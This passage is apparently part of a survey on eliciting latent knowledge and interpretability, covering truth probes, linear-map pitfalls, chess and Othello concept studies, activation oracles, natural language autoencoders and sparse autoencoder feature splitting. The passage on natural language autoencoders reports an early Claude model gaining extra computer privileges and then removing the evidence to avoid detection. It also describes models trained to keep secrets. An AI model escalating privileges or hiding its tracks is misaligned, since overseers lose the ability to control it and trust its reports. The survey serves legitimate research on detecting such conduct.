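| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

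In the last row, the wrong answer gets a perfect score. One can correct a probe that gets everything backwards by reversing it, and Burns and colleagues chose whichever direction was right more than half the time.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. The probe outputs 1 and 0 for questions with the feature, and 0 and 1 for the rest. So the loss can't distinguish truth from other features. Whether a linear probe can express a given feature, and which feature training finds, depends on the network and the data.

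Farquhar and colleagues then tested this on film reviews, using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance, and many of them detected the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues caution that these probes may only have checked whether Alice's word matched the label at the end. They also describe an earlier paper, *Still no lie detector for language models* (2023), in which Levinstein and Herrmann found that the method sometimes learns features unrelated to truth and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee finding the truth.

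Adding more consistency rules may not help much, because the beliefs a model attributes to other people can be as consistent as its own.

### What followed the critics

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) explained why the search succeeds when it does. They removed one term of the loss at a time. On three sets of simple statements, probes trained with only the confidence term scored between 96% and 100%, while those trained with only the consistency term scored between 64% and 70%. The consistency term, which is based on the laws of probability, therefore contributed little to accuracy. The confidence term steers the probe toward directions in which the activations vary a lot, and truth was one of those directions in these datasets.

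Schouten and Bloem's method looks for a direction along which the two activations of a pair nearly cancel out, compared with how much activations vary along that direction. It performs about as well as the original and doesn't depend on the probe's random starting point. They also found that the original was unreliable on datasets that don't isolate a single contrasting feature. Anyone using either method on a new question therefore has to assume that the pairs differ mainly in truth.

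Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested contrast-consistent search alongside newer methods, including some that train on easy questions in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones. None was reliable:

- When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points.
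- When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, the answers of almost every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.
- When a dataset mixed maths problems with value judgements that have no agreed answer, the methods were about as confident about the value judgements as about the maths.

Combining methods helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, because people would use these methods when they had no answers to check against. The tests used models from the Llama 3.1 family, so they don't show how well the methods would work on the strongest current models. But a stronger model might also represent other people's opinions more clearly.

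### A spurious fit with a linear map

A natural way to limit this freedom is to allow only linear mappings. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give some support for this in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. If a property can be read linearly, later parts of a network can easily use it. They add that researchers have found clearly non-linear representations in small recurrent networks, but have not found a variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly and uses causally.

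However, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also produce false readings. For example, the subject of an English sentence might be "the man" or "the woman". Both take a singular verb, so the subject's gender shouldn't affect whether the verb is singular or plural, but a linear map can make it seem to.

Here is a small version with invented numbers. Suppose one activation, g, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Another, n, makes the verb singular when it is negative and plural when it is positive. The map keeps g and replaces n with u = n + g:

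| Sentence | g | n | u | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | −1 | −1 | −2 | singular |
| Woman | 1 | −1 | 0 | singular |
| Man, with u copied from woman | −1 | 1 | 0 | plural |

In the last row, the map recovers n by subtracting g from u, which gives 0 − (−1) = 1, so copying u has made the verb plural. The map created this link between gender and the verb by adding two unrelated activations, but the result makes u look like a variable through which gender controls the verb. *Parasite Features* calls such a variable a parasite feature. The paper proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output, with a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

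The researchers found a parasite of this kind in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The one they found in Llama 3.1 8B was more worrying because this time the algorithm was plausible. Rotations had failed to locate a carry in the model's two-digit addition, but a slightly more flexible linear map succeeded, even on sums it had not been trained on. When the researchers deleted the two directions the map used, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%.

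### Deletion tests and unseen cases

The deletion test works here because it checks whether a component is necessary, while a swap checks whether it is sufficient. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines a component as sufficient for a behaviour if activating it produces the behaviour, and as necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. The false carry was sufficient to change the answer but hardly necessary for addition. It would also fail ARC's sixth condition for knowledge, which requires a feature to lower the model's loss in normal operation.

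But deletion can also lead researchers to reject real features, because models sometimes compensate for a missing part, and the networks described earlier often use several routes to the same answer. If a predictor detected camera hacks in two ways, deleting either one might change very little.

*Parasite Features* also relies on a judgement that two directions are unrelated. That judgement is easy to make for gender and verb number, which linguists understand. If a predictor represents the vault in unfamiliar terms, people may be unable to tell which connections are absurd.

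Swaps and deletions also rely on assumptions. According to *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), researchers who copy activations from one run to another assume that this doesn't switch on normally dormant pathways. The paper recommends that researchers state such assumptions openly. This would make disagreements easier to resolve, but it wouldn't show which assumptions are true of a given network.

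Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some φ can match to it, and they compare the unrestricted-mapping theorem to Putnam's arguments. But they want an explanation to predict what a system will do in new cases. If a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by checking for sameness, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. A mapping unrelated to how the system works is unlikely to predict this.

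This standard is sensible and would have exposed the Pythia maps that failed on new names. It is harder to apply to ELK because it assumes that the network treats new cases like the ones developers can test. The false carry passed on new sums of the same kind. A human simulator passes on every case that people can label, which excludes the dangerous ones.

Developers can still look for places where a mapping stops working. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) sorts inputs by whether their internal values can be swapped, because a single accuracy score doesn't show where an abstraction holds. Suppose swapping a presumed "diamond is safe" variable works between any two ordinary nights but fails when one of the plans involves an unfamiliar command to the camera. The failure would give the owners a reason not to trust the reporter's answer about that plan, though they still wouldn't know whether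 the diamond was gone.

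## Human concepts found inside trained networks

Christiano and colleagues worry about predictors whose variables don't correspond to human concepts. So far, researchers have usually found recognisable concepts inside trained networks, even in a network that learned nothing from people. The best of these studies include controls and interventions, which help to distinguish concepts the network uses from those learned only by a flexible probe.

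### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked whether its network had still learned concepts that human players use. One of the researchers was Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion.

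"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" took many of its concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that scores positions with hand-written formulas for features such as king safety and piece mobility. It added 116 of its own, such as whether a piece is pinned. For each concept, it trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions, at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training. A penalty kept each probe to a small share of the 16,384 activations in a layer. For comparison, it also trained probes on the raw description of the board, and probes to predict random numbers.

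Many concepts were easier to read from the network than from the raw board. A probe on the tenth layer of the trained network explained over 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score, but very little early in training. Another probe detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and its accuracy rose through the layers, which suggests that the network computes some consequences of the opponent's moves. A second training run gave much the same results.

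Even the probes' largest errors made sense. In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such a capture because a separate search deals with it, but AlphaZero's network has to account for it.

The probes failed on some concepts, especially ones about pawns, though the penalty may have caused this. For others, such as threats, accuracy peaked in an early layer and then fell. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar fall in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts such as control of the centre were readable with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. They describe this as a drift toward "alien representations",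 but the fall alone doesn't show that, because a concept doesn't have to stay readable once the network has used it to help choose a move. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this may happen in AlphaZero.

McGrath and colleagues didn't alter the concepts inside AlphaZero to see whether its play changed, so their probes show only a correlation.

### The board inside an Othello network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did make such alterations, using the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares, and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap between their own. The researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million randomly generated games. It received only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, and had to predict legal next moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01%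 of the time. When the researchers left every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, the error rate was still 0.02%, so the network can't simply have memorised the games.

A non-linear probe could read from the trained network whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. The same kind of probe had an error rate of at least 25% on an untrained network. Linear probes had error rates of more than 20% even on the trained network, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form.

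Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation. Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, so a black disc counts as "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. The table gives the best accuracy at any layer:

| Probe | What it reads | Accuracy |
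|---|---|---|
| None (guess the most common contents) | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

To see why a linear probe for colour fails, let m be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black when m × t = 1. A linear probe's weighted sum can't reproduce this product, just as it couldn't compare the two stored bits in the earlier example.

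Nanda and colleagues then changed the network's representation of the board by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations to flip one disc. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test cases, the network made an average of 0.10 mistakes, compared with 2.7 when they left the activations unchanged. Li and colleagues had achieved almost the same result with a more complicated method, which worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. The network therefore uses its representation of the board to predict moves.

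Later work found similar results in other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe works even on a single-layer version. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found further evidence that models learn to represent the board, after training seven types of language model on the game.

Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, the network often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. Altering its internal representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to use both the board and simpler rules.

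The network classified discs as "mine" or "yours", while the first researchers to study it classified them as "black" or "white". Because of this small ontology mismatch, their linear probes failed to recover the board state. The translation is simple, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" into "black" or "white". Researchers also had to guess the right pair of concepts before they could find it in the network, which was easy because they understood the game.

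### Models trained to give wrong answers

A game network is trained to output its best prediction. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a test closer to ELK, using models whose answers can differ from what they know. They trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In Bob's version of addition, for example, a sum is right if its first digit is one too high, so 45 + 32 = 87 counts as true. They trained eight base models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models.

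The researchers trained linear probes only on Alice's easy questions, where people could check the answers, and then applied them to Bob's hard ones. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true statement than to a false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The averages were:

| Probe | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Bob's wrong answers | Bob's hard questions | 0.53 |
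| Best probe trained on Alice's easy questions | Bob's hard questions | 0.79 |
| Trained on correct answers | Alice's hard questions | 0.87 |

The best probe therefore closed about three quarters of the gap between Bob's answers and the model's full knowledge. It closed 89% when the questions were no harder than those in training. Contrast-consistent search closed only 54% of the gap on the hard questions, and 15% when the researchers trained it on all the questions instead of just the easy ones.

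Probes on the middle layers usually still tracked the truth in Bob's prompts, but probes on the last layers sometimes matched Bob's errors instead. Mallen and colleagues chose a layer by a rule that used only the kind of data the probe was trained on, so they didn't need to know the answers to Bob's questions. They also tried millions of random directions as a control and found that directions that separated true from false reasonably well were fairly common, so some of the probes' success was easy to achieve.

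Developers might detect that something is wrong even without reading the right answer. The researchers recorded how the probes' outputs normally varied across layers on Alice's easy questions, then looked for unusual patterns. This method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, although the detector had seen no examples of untruthful answers.

These results are encouraging for training on easy questions, the strategy that failed first in ARC's game. But the models had learned the facts before the researchers taught them Bob's errors, and that extra training changed the models only slightly. When the researchers retrained all of a model's weights instead, most of the probes did somewhat worse. More importantly, a well-informed person would also give the correct answers, so the experiment can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for what such a person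 would believe. It only distinguishes what a model knows from what it outputs.

### Asking a second model about the activations

A probe answers one question, which someone has to choose before training it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer many kinds of question about another model's activations. The researchers run the target model on some text and copy its activations. They give a second model, the oracle, a prompt containing filler words and a question such as "Is this statement true?", and add the copied activations to the oracle's own at the filler words. The oracle starts as a copy of the target model and is trained on about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predictions of the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

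The researchers tested their oracle on the secret-keeping models that Cywiński and colleagues had built. Some of these models hint at a secret word, such as "moon", but never say it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. On other models, which follow a hidden, encoded instruction, the oracle's accuracy was 59%, compared with 52%. Its training had included no activations from models with secrets. Methods that only prompt the secret-keeping model still did better than the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret.

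An oracle can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. In the SmartVault, that would be like reconstructing the video and judging it as a person would. This objection doesn't apply to the secret words, which don't appear in the text, but an oracle that did well on ordinary questions might still be simulating a reader.

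### Describing activations in English

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need to choose a question. Their method uses two language models. One reads an activation vector h and writes a short description of it. The other reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations, which gives ĥ. The researchers train both models to make ĥ as close as possible to h. They measure success by the share of variation the reconstruction explains, where h̄ is the average activation vector:

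- share explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If the descriptions were useless and the second model always predicted h̄, the share would be 0. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reports a share of about 0.6 to 0.8 for three of Anthropic's Claude models. So the descriptions leave out about a fifth to two fifths of the variation, and they cover only one layer of each model.

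The descriptions have led to findings that other evidence confirmed. When Claude was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description included a plan to end it with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time. In another case, the descriptions suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English-speaking user as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers.

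Anthropic also uses the method to check models before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The method's descriptions of the model's activations described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the method revealed cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned.

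Bazzani and Mossing measured how much the descriptions add by testing a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on things it might infer from a text but had probably not learned to report: the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, and the native language of someone writing in English. They asked each question in 32 ways. For almost every wording, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so researchers would need to find other facts that stronger models can't report.

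The method did less well at showing why a model had given a wrong answer. In one test, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark beside a wrong option. Longer training and better versions of the method did not make the descriptions better at showing whether the mark had caused the error. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have answered without the mark, in which case no translation of them could supply it.

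### When a good reconstruction goes with a false description

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify a set of activations without being true of them. If the two models came to use the word "Belgium" whenever the predictor represents a hacked camera, the reconstruction would be excellent, but readers would think the description was about Belgium. A training penalty keeps the descriptions close to ordinary English, which makes them readable but not necessarily true.

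Less extreme versions of this problem occur. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests whether reversing a claim in a description makes the reconstruction worse, and finds that the reconstruction can depend on a claim's wording even when the claim is false. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding those that a language model judged true in a brief final stage of training. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge could reward only claims it could verify, which is the usual limit on human labels in ELK.

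Better reconstruction didn't always make the descriptions more useful. After the first part of training, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the methods Qwen3-8B might have used in maths problems. Bazzani and Mossing think that details that help more with reconstruction may displace facts useful to an investigator. For instance, a description that repeated the original text would allow a very good reconstruction.

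### Chess ideas that grandmasters lacked

Studies that look for familiar concepts can't show whether a network has unfamiliar ones as well. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that people lack. They began with positions in which a late version of AlphaZero and a slightly weaker one preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with worse ones it had considered. They then looked for a direction v, using as few activations as possible, such that at every step t:

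- v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻

Here zₜ⁺ denotes the network's activations on the chosen continuation, and zₜ⁻ its activations on a worse one. Such a direction may represent an idea that leads AlphaZero to choose the first continuation over the second.

The researchers discarded most of these directions. They first tried teaching each idea to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves, by training it on example positions. A selection rule at this stage removed 97.6% of the directions. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games accounted for those directions just as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games did.

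Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tested the ideas that remained. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
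| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this gain, but given the spread of results, the standard error across the 13 ideas can't be less than about 0.3. The gain still looks real, but it is much less certain than reported. All four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's special ideas, so there is no comparison with players who studied its ordinary games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from learning to look for strange moves in general.

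The ideas are also partly familiar. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the black king, before retreating the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it. The weakness later allows White to give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. Strong players know each part of this plan but wouldn't normally combine them. Schut and colleagues found it hard to describe what the puzzles for one idea had in common, but the players could learn from examples.

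### New words for a network's concepts

If a concept has no name, people could invent one. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines have different concepts and need new words to communicate about them. They say a good new word is general enough to reuse but specific enough to convey something precise. They show that one new word can control the length of a language model's answers and that another can make them more varied.

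People already understand length and variety, so these examples show that a new word can give better control over a model, but not that the model has concepts people lack. The argument is more persuasive for cases like AlphaZero's plans. In the Game of Life, a word for "glider gun" would let people understand a warning they would otherwise not believe. However, they would have to learn the word from cases they could check, so it would carry the same risk as any label. If every example of a new word for camera tampering came from clumsy attempts, people might understand the word too narrowly. The vault's owners would also still need a translation, because they want to know whether they have a diamond.

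### How much the matches show

The strongest evidence against alien ontologies comes from AlphaZero and Othello-GPT, because neither network was trained on human language, and AlphaZero didn't learn from human games either. But chess and Othello have exact rules and small boards, and any strong chess player has to track threats and king safety. A model that predicts what happens in a building full of people and machines has many more ways to divide up events.

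Language models are weaker evidence because they learn from human writing. Representing diamonds much as people do helps a model predict what people write about diamonds. Representing what people believe also helps, so the same training that makes translation easier makes human simulation easier too.

The methods also favour familiar concepts. Probes find only what researchers have labelled, and activation oracles answer in human language. The models that describe activations first learn from summaries that Claude wrote. Sparse autoencoders don't start from a list of concepts, but people or language models name their features afterwards. The size of the dictionary also affects which features appear. Šekrst and Geld note that a name may describe something that usually accompanies the feature rather than the feature itself, and so fail on new data.

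The 20% to 40% of variation in Claude's activations that the short descriptions miss could include exact wording, noise, or familiar ideas that didn't fit, so it should not all be treated as alien. A small share of the variation could also matter a great deal. For example, a single feature for a hacked camera might be important but contribute almost nothing to the total.

### A fair test for alien concepts

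A fair test needs a network that does better than people at a task with checkable results, and preferably one that hasn't learned from human text. It should also be able to come out either way. One design would be:

1. Before looking at the results, choose a list of human concepts and a limit on how long and how costly the translation may be.
2. Use that translation to reconstruct the network's activations from the human concepts, and run the network on the reconstruction.
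3. As a control, run it on activations with random errors of the same size.
4. Where performance drops more than it does in the control, search the missing part for features that affect the output, without using human labels.
5. Try to teach those features to people, and compare their progress with that of people who study ordinary examples for the same amount of time.

Suppose a chess network finds the best move in 90% of positions and grandmasters find it in 60%. If the network still scores 88% on the reconstruction, human concepts account for nearly all of its skill. If it scores 60% on the reconstruction but 85% with random errors, most of its advantage depends on something missing from the list or the translation. If grandmasters can learn the missing features, people can understand them even though they were new. If grandmasters can't learn them, the features may be beyond human understanding,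 or the teaching may be poor.

Schut and colleagues come closest to this design. They searched without human labels and tried to teach what they found, but they didn't measure how much of AlphaZero's strength depends on those ideas. A test for ELK would also need cases where the evidence misleads even well-informed people and only the experimenters know the truth, such as a staged theft hidden by a convincing fake video. If a reporter trained only on cases that people judged correctly still reported the theft, that would show it could translate the network's knowledge even when people would have believed something else.

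## Feature splitting and the lack of a standard unit

Searching a network for unfamiliar concepts requires first dividing its activations into parts. Sparse autoencoders are often used for this, but the parts they find depend on the dictionary size and even on the random initialization. This matters for ELK because a translation needs a list of things to translate.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

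The encoder, the first half of a sparse autoencoder, takes a vector of activations x and calculates how active each entry in the dictionary should be. The decoder gives each entry a direction, multiplies it by the entry's activity, and adds up the results to reconstruct x. With f for the list of activities and x̂ for the reconstruction:

- encoder: f = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ)
- decoder: x̂ = W_d f + b_d
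- loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The loss is the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity and is weighted by λ. Gradient descent adjusts both halves of the autoencoder to lower the average loss. Developers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by making activities smaller and directions longer. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k most active entries.

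The sparsity penalty is based on a guess that only a few of a network's features matter to any one input. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction error is directly tied to the model's behavior.

An invented example shows what the penalty does. Suppose a model represents each punctuation mark as a shared direction g plus a direction of its own, so that its activations for a comma are g + c. Full stops and question marks work the same way, all three marks are equally common, and all four directions have length 1 and are at right angles. With λ = 0.1, three possible dictionaries compare as follows:

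| Dictionary | Reconstruction error | Total activity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry for all punctuation | 0.67 | 1.15 | 0.78 |
| One entry for g and one for each mark's own direction | 0 | 2 | 0.20 |
| One entry for each whole mark | 0 | 1.41 | 0.14 |

The single entry points towards the average of the three marks, so it loses the differences between them. The four entries in the second row reconstruct everything, but reconstructing a comma takes two of them. In the last row, one entry points along g + c and reconstructs the comma by itself, with an activity of √2. A dictionary with room for several entries therefore gets its lowest loss by replacing the general entry with narrow ones. It then has no entry for punctuation in general, although g is still part of all three directions.

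### One base64 feature becomes many

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues first described this effect and named it feature splitting. They trained dictionaries of several sizes on a one-layer transformer. The dictionary with 512 entries had one entry that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 entries had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

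The three entries made sense. One responded mostly to letters in base64, one to digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The digit entry made the model less likely to predict another digit. This is correct, because the tokeniser would have merged two consecutive digits into one token. So the narrower entries reflected a real difference in the model's predictions.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters. A small dictionary would then summarize a large one, and its exact size would matter little. In their own dictionaries, however, features at one size could both split and merge to form the features at the next, so the dictionaries didn't form a neat tree.

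### A general feature with holes in it

In feature absorption, a general entry remains but is inactive on some of the cases it seems to cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this while studying how the language model Gemma 2 2B names the first letter of a word. One entry appeared to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but not on "short". Another entry, which responded to variants of "short", was active instead.

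The entry for "short" contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction. This component was about a fifth as large as the general entry's, but the "short" entry was about five times as active, which made up for the difference. Deleting the "short" entry's contribution greatly weakened the model's preference for the right letter, but had little effect if the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from that entry. The "short" entry had therefore replaced the general entry as the source of first-letter information for this word.

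The same model also had a harmless split, in which one entry responded to words starting with a capital L and another to words starting with a small l. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses sets to distinguish splitting from absorption. After a split, the narrow entries together cover the general entry's cases, whereas in absorption the general entry misses part of a narrower concept that falls within it.

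Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss. Let p₁₁ be the probability that the general and narrow features occur together, and p₁₀ the probability that the general one occurs alone. The narrow one never occurs alone. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. Reconstruction is perfect at every δ, and the average total activity is:

- p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

If the general feature occurs in 25% of inputs and the narrow one in 5%, full absorption cuts the total from 0.30 to 0.25. This assumes that the narrow entry's direction can grow longer than 1. If its length is fixed at 1, the total still falls, but only to about 0.27.

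They also trained autoencoders on artificial data made from four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but it produced absorption when one occurred only together with another. This is good evidence that the training objective can cause absorption, since the features were known and an unfamiliar ontology can't explain the result.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. None had entries that recognised first letters as well as a linear probe did. The probe had the advantage of training on labelled examples, while the dictionaries were trained without labels. But on this evidence, someone who already has labels and wants to read one property has little reason to use a dictionary.

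*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that average absorption rates reached about 0.35 in a broad comparison and rose with the dictionary's size and sparsity. It also notes that these rates depend on the directions that probes find, which may not be the model's own units. That caution about the averages is fair, but the deletion test on "short" shows that at least this hole mattered to the model's answer.

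### Stitching dictionaries together

Researchers had hoped to find canonical units, which *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines as unique, complete and atomic. A complete set leaves nothing out, and an atomic unit has no smaller parts. Leask and colleagues tested for completeness by "stitching" entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, using eight GPT-2 Small dictionaries that ranged from 768 to 98,304 entries.

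If adding an entry from the larger dictionary to the smaller one lowers the reconstruction error, the smaller dictionary lacked that information. If the error rises, the combined dictionary represents the same information twice, and the researchers have to remove the old entries that overlap with the new one. "Make sure" is an example of missing information: the dictionary with 1,536 entries had an entry for it, but the dictionary with 768 had nothing similar. Of the 1,536 entries, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary.

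The average error fell from 2.72 with the smallest dictionary to 1.14 with the largest. It was still falling at the last step, so none of the dictionaries was complete.

Larger dictionaries can also combine unrelated features. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six entries are enough to describe any coloured shape, but each shape needs two of them, such as "blue" and "square". With nine entries, each combination can have its own. Sparsity favours this arrangement, even though "blue square" adds no information to "blue" and "square".

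To see whether real entries are combinations like this, they trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one of their dictionaries. It had 2,304 entries and used about four to reconstruct each direction. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. It split an entry for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry from five options 73% of the time.

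These decompositions explain only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the large dictionary's entries can't be simply sums of the smaller parts. The second autoencoder is also trained to favour sparsity, so its parts may not be atomic either. Being able to decompose an entry also doesn't show which level the model uses. In the punctuation example, g + c splits into g and c whether later layers respond to punctuation in general or treat each mark separately, and only experiments on those layers could show which they do.

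### Different entries from the same data

Canonical units should also be unique, so two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights. They paired up the entries of two dictionaries as closely as possible, and counted a pair as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

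The two runs shared only 30% of their entries for one layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 entries per dictionary. They shared 42% for the smaller Pythia 160M, with 32,000 entries per dictionary. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in an average dictionary had no match in any of the others. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Autoencoders with the ordinary sparsity penalty overlapped more between runs than those that keep only the k most active entries.

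Some unmatched entries were still easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run can therefore miss concepts that people would recognise, so a concept's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and measured how often each entry reappeared. The average was about 75%, with many entries recurring in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. Removing unstable entries hurt reconstruction and prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their being active less often.

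The unstable entries also weren't random, since together they filled much the same region of activation space in each run, even though individual directions rarely reappeared. Two runs may therefore capture the same information but divide it along different axes.

Many of the unstable entries responded only to word fragments or punctuation. But Gerasimov and colleagues measured average effects over ordinary text, which are weak evidence about rare features such as the hacked-camera feature mentioned earlier.

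### When two entries count as the same

All these counts depend on what "the same feature" means. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compare several definitions, including similar directions, activity on the same inputs, and similar effects on the model's output. They prove that two entries can have the same direction but never be active together, or have directions at right angles but always be active together.

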